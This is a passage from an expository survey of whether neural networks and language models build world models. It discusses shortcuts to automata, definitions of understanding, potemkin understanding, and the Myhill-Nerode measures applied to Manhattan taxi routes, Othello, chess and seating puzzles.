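| 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | 13 |

A network with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is enough for the table of twenty-move histories, but the table of 100-move histories would need more than 10³⁰ times that capacity, even at one bit per history. So if a network answers correctly on randomly drawn histories of 100 moves, it is not looking up whole histories.

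The model could still be using heuristics, because the number of rules need not grow with the number of histories. The rule "After an L, R is legal" takes up the same space whether it applies to a hundred walks or to 10⁴³. Block saw that a machine could save memory this way, and suggested combining relatively few stored conversations with tricks like those of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's program, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords in order of rank. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it would choose one of its replies about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody". It could respond aptly to sentences nobody had foreseen, and it fooled many people in short conversations.

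According to Millière and Buckner, the more sophisticated sceptics about language models now take a similar position. They grant that the models are not lookup tables, but hold that they mostly interpolate, succeeding on inputs close enough to their training examples and becoming unreliable further away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely English sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a model that applied it would do equally well on both. A preference for likely sentences explains the gap, and it would help even with messages the model had never seen.

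*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a different kind of unevenness, in which a model might judge "a person breathing" plausible but "a dentist breathing" implausible. A general rule about people would cover dentists, so such inconsistencies suggest that the model has learned narrower pieces of knowledge instead.

### Correct answers without step-by-step simulation

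A network can have the general rule without running through the moves one at a time. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens. A transformer with twelve layers cannot update a position a hundred times in succession within a single pass, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it can still compute the position exactly.

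"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" studies systems with a transition function and finitely many states and possible inputs, and looks for networks that compute the state after each input. It calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T. To exclude enormous tables, it considers shortcuts whose other dimensions grow no faster than a polynomial in T. Its first theorem shows that such a shortcut always exists, with a number of layers proportional to log T.

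The method treats each move as a function from positions to positions. The pair R, R, for example, takes 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The network combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds are enough to cover 100 moves, since 2⁷ = 128. Many of the intermediate results describe the effect of a stretch of moves from any starting position, but don't include the agent's actual position.

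Another of their theorems concerns an agent on a line that stays where it is if it tries to move past an end, whereas in the running example that move is illegal. Comparing the numbers of Rs and Ls no longer works, because L, R now takes the agent from 1 to 2 even though the numbers are equal. But two layers are still enough, however long the line and the walk, because the network can find the last time the agent was at an end and count the moves since then. Liu and colleagues also show that no fixed number of layers is enough for some other systems, the smallest of which has 60 states, unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. Complexity theorists do not expect them to be.

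Networks also learn shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with between one and sixteen layers on 19 such systems, using at most a million random sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of twenty training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. In networks trained on the line, some components detected when the agent was at an end, as the proof suggests they might.

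So a perfect score does not show that a network simulates the domain step by step in its activations. It could be using a shortcut, like the network that recounts all the Rs and Ls for each question. The shortcuts in the proofs are exact for every sequence of the given length, so a network that doesn't simulate each step is not necessarily relying on unreliable rules of thumb.

Shortcuts that networks learn from examples can still be fragile. For example, a transformer tracking a switch that each input either flips or leaves alone can count the flips and then work out whether the total is odd or even. But it may learn the second step separately for each total, and so make mistakes on totals that were rare in training. In the experiments, accuracy fell when flips became more or less frequent than in the training data, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Networks that update a state after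 every input kept perfect accuracy, as did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states. A tester who suspects that a network is counting should therefore include histories with unusual counts, such as a hundred-move walk on the line with no "stay".

### What understanding adds to prediction

On one view, understanding adds nothing to answering well. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define it by answers alone, for people and machines alike. They describe a subject by a set of questions, a probability for each question q, and a score S between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. A system understands the subject if

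E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG and P(S(q, ans(q)) = 0) ≤ RID.

The first condition requires the average score to reach a passing grade, such as 0.7. The second requires ridiculous answers, which score 0, to be very rare, for instance no more than one in a thousand. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that explanations can reduce the number of questions needed, because a good explanation of one answer implies the answers to many similar questions.

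Under this definition, whether a program understands a domain depends on the set of questions. The program that counts only the last ten moves would understand the line if the questions were about short walks, but might not if they were about long ones.

In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (2005), the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks argued that scientists understand phenomena through theories that are intelligible to them, and that which theories are intelligible depends on the context. In a later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt wrote that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will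 raise the pressure, before calculating by how much.

Someone who understands the line can also see that equal numbers of Rs and Ls, in any legal order, always bring the agent back to 1. A program that looks up each move in the transition table gets every such walk right without containing this general fact in any obvious form. One could test for this understanding by asking whether rearranging the moves of a legal walk into another legal walk can ever change the final position.

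The criterion is hard to apply to a network, because a network calculates all its answers. If "without exact calculations" means with much less work than a full simulation, the two-layer shortcut for the line seems to qualify, although it gives exact positions and no qualitative insight. Seeing a theory's consequences quickly also doesn't guarantee that the theory is right. The reviewer of de Regt's book objects that a just-so story might be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the data without giving any understanding.

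James Woodward ties explanation to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Mitchell gives the example of a street photograph showing a dog and a woman on a phone. People who look at it can say what would probably happen if an approaching driver sounded the horn.

On the line, suppose an agent at an end stayed put when told to move further. Starting from position 1, the moves L, R would then lead to 2. A program that computes 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls would output 1, although it is right about every legal history in the original world. A program that uses the transition table could give the right answer if the two illegal entries were filled in. Such questions are useful because they distinguish rules that agree on every actual case, but they require a system that accepts a description of the change. A network trained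 on bare lists of moves does not, so researchers have to alter its surroundings, as Vafa and colleagues did with detours in Manhattan. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a system might know the actual rules and be bad at revising them.

Some researchers who build world models for physical environments now prioritise understanding over prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that such a model should mainly help to interpret the present situation, and that prediction should be used to test that interpretation through counterfactual simulation.

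### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could track objects, their states and the rules by which they change, yet still lack human-level understanding. They decline to define understanding because philosophers have not agreed on a definition, and instead discuss three cases.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips over the first. Chains of falling dominoes then try out possible divisors, and a particular stretch falls only if one of them divides 641. It stays standing because 641 is prime. This is a better explanation than one based on individual dominoes, which can only be that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell and so raises the same question about the neighbours. Someone who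 knows that the machine tests for primes and that 643 is prime can also predict, without simulating any dominoes, that the stretch will stay standing for 643.

The second case is mathematical proof. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that a finite list contained them all, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. A program can check each step without any indication of why someone would think of adding 1. Gupta and Pruthi quote Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. They also list other abilities that mathematicians associate with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step and summarising the strategy.

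The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons occupy only certain orbits and emit light when they jump to a lower one. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that nobody understands this theory without knowing that it was meant to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Someone could picture every jump correctly without knowing this.

One could reply that a world model could have more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states may contain any abstraction, any kind of understanding can count as a world model and the idea can no longer be tested. One of the paper's reviewers found their argument circular, because they define world models narrowly and then object that the definition leaves things out.

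The reviewer is right, at least about the dominoes. The claim that a network represents whether the domino machine has found a divisor is specific. Researchers could refute it by showing that they can't recover this fact from the activations with a simple function, or that altering the activations that encode it leaves the predictions unchanged. Testability is a problem only if people choose the abstraction after seeing the results.

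The Bohr example has less bearing on the behavioural criterion. A language model trained on physics textbooks can presumably say why Bohr proposed the theory without being able to simulate an atom, and a system could also have a working model without knowing the history. Not knowing the history therefore doesn't count against a system when the question is whether it represents what electrons do. The proof example is harder to dismiss, because choosing a useful step requires more than knowing which steps are legal. Another reviewer mentioned that Gemini Deep Think had solved five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seems to go beyond checking. Gupta and Pruthi could accept this, because they don't deny that AI systems can understand, only that understanding consists in having a world model.

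### People, rats and the double standard

A systematic error does not by itself prove that a language model has no representation of a domain, since people also use heuristics and hold distorted maps. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California. Reno is actually to the west, but most of Nevada is east of most of California, and people apparently infer the positions of the cities from those of the states. This mistake doesn't show that they have no representation of American geography.

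Insisting that a model work as people do would also be unfair. Block imagines meeting Martians who behave like humans, write for human journals and make enjoyable films, but have very different psychological mechanisms. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". Block's argument excludes one very simple way of producing behaviour and leaves many others open.

But the same score can justify different conclusions about a person and a language model. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, points out that people take for granted that others represent things much as they do, and that until recently they had never met anything non-human that could hold a conversation. They cannot take this for granted with a language model. Teachers also know from long experience how people without understanding fail, and so which tests would catch them, whereas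 researchers are still finding out how language models fail.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about rats. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik used a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to food. The short and medium routes shared their final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats that met the barrier on the short route tended to go back and take the long one, skipping the medium route, which the barrier also closed. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered eighteen new paths that fanned out from the starting area. The path the rats chose most often led almost straight towards where the food had been.

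Tolman concluded that rats have something like a map of their surroundings. Psychologists who explained learning by links between stimuli and responses looked for simpler causes. In the 1946 experiment, a lamp had hung near the food, so a rat that simply ran towards the light would have chosen the same path. Later attempts to repeat the experiments gave mixed results. Stronger evidence came in 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that certain neurons in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in a particular place. Li and colleagues count these place cells, and the grid cells other researchers found later, as world models that rats rely on to navigate. Researchers who ask whether a language model is relying on a simpler cue, like the lamp, are applying a standard that psychologists already applied to animals.

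### When a test for people is valid for a model

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned the point about human errors into a formal argument. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each piece as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which together with f* make up the set Fₕ. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that nobody with an interpretation in Fₕ can answer correctly without having the correct one:

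if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*.

A good exam works because it contains keystones. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, Fₗ. If a model answers a whole keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call its understanding a "potemkin", after the sham Potemkin villages. They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Strictly, the requirement is a little weaker, because a test would also work if models made errors that people don't make and its questions happened to catch them. But people who write exams for students have no reason to include such questions.

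A person learning how the line works might confuse L with R or think that the agent starts at 0. Asking where R, R, L leads would expose either mistake, so for people this question might be a keystone. The program that counts only the last ten moves gives the correct answer, 2, despite an error that a person would be unlikely to make.

To see how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to say whether examples of the concept were genuine, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. Experts, the researchers or automatic checks marked the answers. The models got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They got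 about 27% of the classification tasks wrong, which the paper reports as a potemkin rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would give 1. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme in that scheme, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

A second experiment tested whether models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query judged whether what it had produced was a genuine example. On the same doubled scale, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In a third experiment, models answered questions related to ones they had already got right and then graded their own answers. The average was 0.62 and o3-mini scored 0.66, so its consistency in the second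 experiment did not extend to this one. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. This interpretation requires counting every slip in answering or grading as a failure to understand the concept.

The study makes a good case that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Its comparison with people is less convincing, because the researchers did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Such people would be unlikely to make some of the mistakes it shows, but someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post is an example of it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and error rates may be much lower now.

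*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but judged definitions unreliably when the context was right, sometimes rejecting correct ones. Testing these models would require pairs of definitions that use the same vocabulary and differ only in how they connect the concepts.

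## Whether a model keeps track of the same states as the domain

Paired inputs can also test whether a model keeps track of a domain's states. If two histories of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks the position should treat them alike from then on. If they lead to different positions, it should eventually treat them differently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the paper with the Manhattan taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measures that use only the model's outputs and the domain's rules. Several networks that had passed the usual legal-move test scored badly on them. The meaning of the low scores is disputed, because Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map inside one of these networks.

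### What it takes to recover a domain

Vafa and colleagues assume that the domain is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed starting state, finitely many states and tokens, and no randomness. Every illegal move leads to an extra "reject" state, and no move leads out of it. The line has six states, one for each position and one for rejection. For example, the transition function gives δ(3, R) = 4, but δ(5, R) is the reject state.

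Let Lᵂ(q) be the set of all sequences of moves that are legal from state q. Let Lᵐ(s) be the set of all sequences that a model m could produce after the history s, meaning that it gives every token in them a positive probability. The model recovers the domain if

Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q) for every legal state q and every history s that leads to q.

For instance, after R, R, a model that had recovered the line could produce L, L or R, R next, but never R, R, R.

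Recovery concerns whole sequences, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to exact next-token prediction. A model's next-token predictions are exact if, after every legal history, it gives a positive probability to every legal token and zero to every illegal one. Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because single tokens are themselves short continuations. Conversely, a longer sequence is legal exactly when each token is legal after those before it, and the model can produce it exactly when it gives each of those tokens a positive probability, so a model with exact next-token predictions can produce all the legal sequences and no others.

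This does not justify the next-token test, which earlier studies of chess and Othello used. The test counts how often a model's most probable token is a legal move, so it checks only that token, whereas exact prediction requires the model to be right about all of them. The program that always outputs "stay" passes the test every time on the line, but it recovers little of the domain, since it can produce only one of the 95 legal sequences of five moves from position 1.

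The proof also requires exact predictions after every history. Predictions that are exact after almost every history may be very weak evidence that a model tracks the domain's states, as Vafa and colleagues show with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But with 1,000 rows, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of possible states, and the program's predictions are exact in all of them. If it played a whole game by itself, all 7,000 of its moves would be legal about once in 90 billion attempts.

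### States as sets of possible futures

The measures that Vafa and colleagues propose instead come from a 1950s theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Myhill and Nerode proved that a finite automaton can describe the legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so for any two of its states some sequence is legal from one but not from the other.

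On the line, L is illegal only at position 1, and R is illegal only at position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so telling them apart takes a sequence of at least two moves. The sequence L, L is legal from 3 but not from 2, and R, R is legal from 3 but not from 4. A test that checks only the next move cannot detect whether a model fails to distinguish these three positions.

For a pair of states, the Myhill-Nerode interior is the set of sequences that are legal from both. The boundary is the set of sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move. The boundary for state 3 against state 2 includes L, L and also "stay", L, L. The boundary for state 2 against state 3 includes R, R, R. Even the shortest sequence in a boundary can be several moves long. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal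 next moves. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them.

This approach distinguishes two states only if they eventually differ in which moves are legal. Suppose an agent at the end of the line stayed put when told to move further. Every sequence would then be legal and all histories would be equivalent, so the smallest automaton would have a single state, which a model could recover without tracking the agent. Legality is therefore a good guide to states in board games and street networks, but not at a command line, where a user can type anything and the important differences are in what happens next.

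### Compression and distinction on the line

Compression measures whether a model treats histories alike when they end in the same state. The histories R and R, L, R both end at 2, so the same sequences are legal after both and the true boundary is empty. A model scores 1 on this pair if it allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if it allows any continuation after one but not the other. A program that counted only the last two moves would place the agent at 2 after R but at 1 after R, L, R. It would score 0 because it would allow L after the first history and forbid it after the second.

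Distinction measures whether a model treats histories that end in different states differently. Take R, R, which ends at 3, and R, which ends at 2. A model that distinguishes them should allow L, L after R, R but not after R. If we swap the two histories, it should allow R, R, R after R but not after R, R. Let B be the true boundary and Bᵐ the boundary that the model's own verdicts imply. Let D be all the sequences that are really legal after the first history and not the second, and Dᵐ those that the model allows after the first and not the second. Then

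recall = |B ∩ Dᵐ| / |B| and precision = |Bᵐ ∩ D| / |Bᵐ|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Each measure catches errors that the other misses. The program that always outputs "stay" treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression and a recall of 0. Another program could keep an exact count but never output "stay" after more than two moves. It would allow L, L and R, R, R in the right places, but it would fail compression because "stay" would be possible after R but not after R, L, R.

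Real boundaries are usually too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. To test compression, they have the network generate 30 continuations of one history in a pair and check that every token is also acceptable when the same continuation follows the other history. Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so a token counts as acceptable if its probability is above a threshold, normally 0.01. The pair fails if any token is unacceptable.

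This makes compression a strict measure. If the 30 continuations averaged 50 moves, each pair would involve 1,500 checks, and a network that randomly failed only one check in about 2,200 would still fail half the pairs. A compression score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the network's map is wrong.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of directions and an end token. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million possible states.

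One dataset contains the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014, not the routes the drivers took. Another contains the shortest routes under 50 random traffic patterns, and a third contains random walks through the streets. For each dataset, the researchers trained transformers with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and analysed the better one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple function that predicts the current intersection from the network's activations.

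| Training routes | Sequences | Parameters | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

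The next-token scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Nobody would expect the low compression scores from these figures. The random-walk network's compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared continuations of only one move, but it fell to 50% when they used complete continuations.

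Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each network and drew the streets that would make those routes possible, to see what map the outputs implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, the algorithm added a street of limited length, chosen to legalise as many of the following turns as possible. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The researchers concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

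To test whether any map drawn from routes with a few errors would look like this, the researchers took correct routes, introduced random errors at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those. It looked much more like Manhattan. This rules out the idea that the network had a perfect map and made occasional random errors, though it could still have had a perfect map and made more systematic errors, such as repeatedly confusing one intersection with another.

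Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one. They chose the replacement either at random or adversarially, by taking the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

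| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
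| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest routes average a little under 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of them would include any detour. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network trained on shortest routes fail. The random-walk network handled detours at half of all turns, so its compression score of 0.50 was a poor guide to how it would handle an ordinary road closure, and its near-perfect distinction scores were a better one.

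### Othello and seating puzzles

The same measures distinguished two Othello-playing networks that other researchers had built and inspected for signs of an internal board. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic games. Both did well on the next-token test and on probes for the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic network 97%.

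A transformer that learns only from lists of moves can therefore pass both tests almost perfectly. The comparison also shows that the next-token test can reveal little in Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game, and all became almost perfect at predicting a single move.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit every statement so far, and a new statement is legal if at least one of those arrangements also fits it. When the statements left only one possible arrangement, GPT-4 always found it. But its compression score was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the larger of two Qwen 1.5 models, and no model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

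The researchers could not see these models' token probabilities, so they gave each model pairs of equivalent sets of statements and asked, after each set, whether each of the same five further statements was possible. They counted a compression failure if any answer differed between the two sets. A model that judged 84% of individual statements correctly, with independent errors, would give matching answers on all five about 21% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore compatible with judging most statements correctly, but it does show that GPT-4 could solve the finished puzzle without consistently grasping what each set of statements allowed. All eight models are now far behind the best available, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

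### Repeats and newer tests

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, repeated the experiment on shortest routes with a network of the smaller size. Its compression was 0.108 and its distinction recall 0.210, almost the same as before. They then tried to improve these scores by training networks to predict several tokens ahead and to match their own later activations. In the best version, the average similarity between activations after two routes to the same state rose from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But compression rose only to 0.143, and the share of routes that survived detours at a rate of 1% rose from 0.69 to 0.73.

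Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, offer a reason why ordinary training might produce poor compression. A transformer can look up any earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so nothing forces it to summarise the history. They add an objective that trains the network to predict its own next internal state from the present one and the next token. They prove that if a network meets this objective perfectly and also predicts tokens perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the history that matters for predicting later tokens. This does not guarantee compression, since a complete copy of the history would also meet that condition. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression inside a network more directly, by how much the sets of active neurons overlap after two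 prompts that lead to the same state.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used a harder version of the next-token test in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks, and those with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. They then tested each network against an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

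These studies all use small networks that learned a single domain from scratch. The closest evidence for current general-purpose models addresses the more direct question of whether a model can work out the state from the rules and a list of events. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, explained the rules for changing it, listed the changes and asked for the final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the six, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one change and 13% of the time after 64. With an independent 5% chance of error at each change, it would have been right only about 4% of the time after 64, so its errors did not simply accumulate at the initial rate. Every model sometimes gave the right grid for a longer list of changes after getting a shorter part of the same list wrong.

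A prompted model may also score low because of the prompt. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which evaluates language models on chess positions, reports that a model can give substantially different states when the phrasing, format or use of intermediate reasoning changes.

### Illegal moves and unlikely ones

The threshold of 0.01 is a weak point in the taxi results. A perfect predictor of random walks on the line gives every legal move a probability of at least 1/3 and every illegal move zero, so any threshold below 1/3 would lead to the same verdict. Real networks have no such gap. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests on the random-walk network with different thresholds, using smaller samples than in the main results:

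| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold. No threshold gives perfect scores on both measures, but a network with a compression of 0.79 and a recall of 0.97 seems much closer to recovering Manhattan's street map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The networks trained on shortest routes do badly on at least one measure at every threshold.

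Laufer and Kleinberg's *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* compares probabilities instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A model matches an automaton to the extent that it behaves similarly after histories that lead to the same state and gives sufficiently different probabilities to the continuations that distinguish two states. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by considering only the move the network chooses. However, soundness has the same weakness as the next-token test, because the program that always outputs "stay" is sound on the line.

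The threshold matters most when the training data contain only sensible moves. If every training walk on the line took the shortest way to a goal, L would never follow R. A perfect predictor of those walks would give L a probability of zero after R, so it would fail to recover the line. It would treat legal but poor moves like illegal ones, which may not be a mistake, since nothing in its data distinguishes the two. The same effect could explain much of the difference between championship and synthetic Othello, and the low recall of the taxi networks trained on shortest routes.

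It is a less convincing explanation of their low compression. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the taxi got there, so a perfect predictor of shortest routes should continue the same way after both histories. The test histories came from random walks, which may have made the network's predictions unreliable, although Vafa and colleagues used only histories in which the network had given every token a probability above the threshold. They also found that compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. Shortest routes never double back, so the network may have ruled out the street the taxi had just used, which could differ between the two histories. In the dataset with traffic, some difference between the continuations could even be correct, because the route so far is a clue to which of the 50 traffic patterns applies.

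Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) provide better evidence about training data in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, because they used the same number of training plans in each comparison, whereas the random-walk taxi network had far more data than the others. They fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion parameters on plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. The resulting models solved nearly all new problems of the same size, whichever kind of plan they were trained on. They then stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random walks did so about 81% of the time, and models trained on optimal plans about 9%. Yet linear probes on the activations of both kinds of model could distinguish legal from illegal actions almost perfectly.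 The models trained on optimal plans evidently had information about which actions were legal, but their output probabilities reflected what a good planner would do.

Random training data are not always better. Emami and colleagues trained models on problems with three to five blocks, then tested them with six. Models trained on random walks reached the goal in none of the problems, compared with 59% for those trained on optimal plans and 53% for those trained on random walks that never returned to an earlier state. In Balogh and Jelasity's study, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent who moved at random, compared with 11% for the network trained on human games. The human-trained network's advantage shrank when games began with random moves. Both results make it hard to treat a high score on legal moves as a general measure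 of how well a model will handle new situations. In later work, Vafa and colleagues instead examined how models adapt to new tasks.

### Beyond finite automata

Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is the restriction to finite automata. This restriction excludes domains with unlimited memory, chance or hidden information, and it also requires researchers to know the true automaton well enough to check every continuation. They expect the idea of comparing histories by their futures to apply more widely, and later work supports this. Balogh and Jelasity need only a function that gives the legal moves after any history, and Laufer and Kleinberg discuss extending their measure to languages that no finite automaton can describe.

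*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden domains that involve chance. It groups two histories together if every strategy available to an agent with limited memory and time would lead to the same probabilities of future observations after either one. This can also tell states apart in domains where every action is legal. Suppose the agent on the line stays put when it bumps into an end, and each bump appears in the record. All sequences are legal, but L, L causes a bump from 2 and not from 3, so the two positions differ again.

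A more basic difficulty is that exact recovery may be an unrealistic standard. Balogh and Jelasity cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no method can be guaranteed to learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even if a finite automaton generates them. Under reasonable assumptions, a method can in theory learn to produce only legal sequences, though perhaps not all of them. It is therefore not surprising when a model fails to recover a domain exactly, and it is more useful to ask how large its errors are and where they occur.

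### An accurate map and an unreliable position

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk taxi network and found that most of its errors did not come from a bad map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. The network's internal marker for an intersection indicated exactly the right set of legal turns in 99.4% of cases. They showed by altering activations that the network used these markers to choose its turns. Its representation of which street leads where was good but less complete, and a probe found the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns.

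The network was weak at keeping track of the taxi's position on this map. Its markers for thousands of intersections shared a small part of its activations and partly overlapped. When the signal for the current intersection weakened, the marker for another could strengthen and make the network favour a turn that was illegal at the taxi's real position. This happened mostly on routes unlike those in training, particularly when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations were rare in the training data but much more common when researchers sampled distant destinations or imposed detours.

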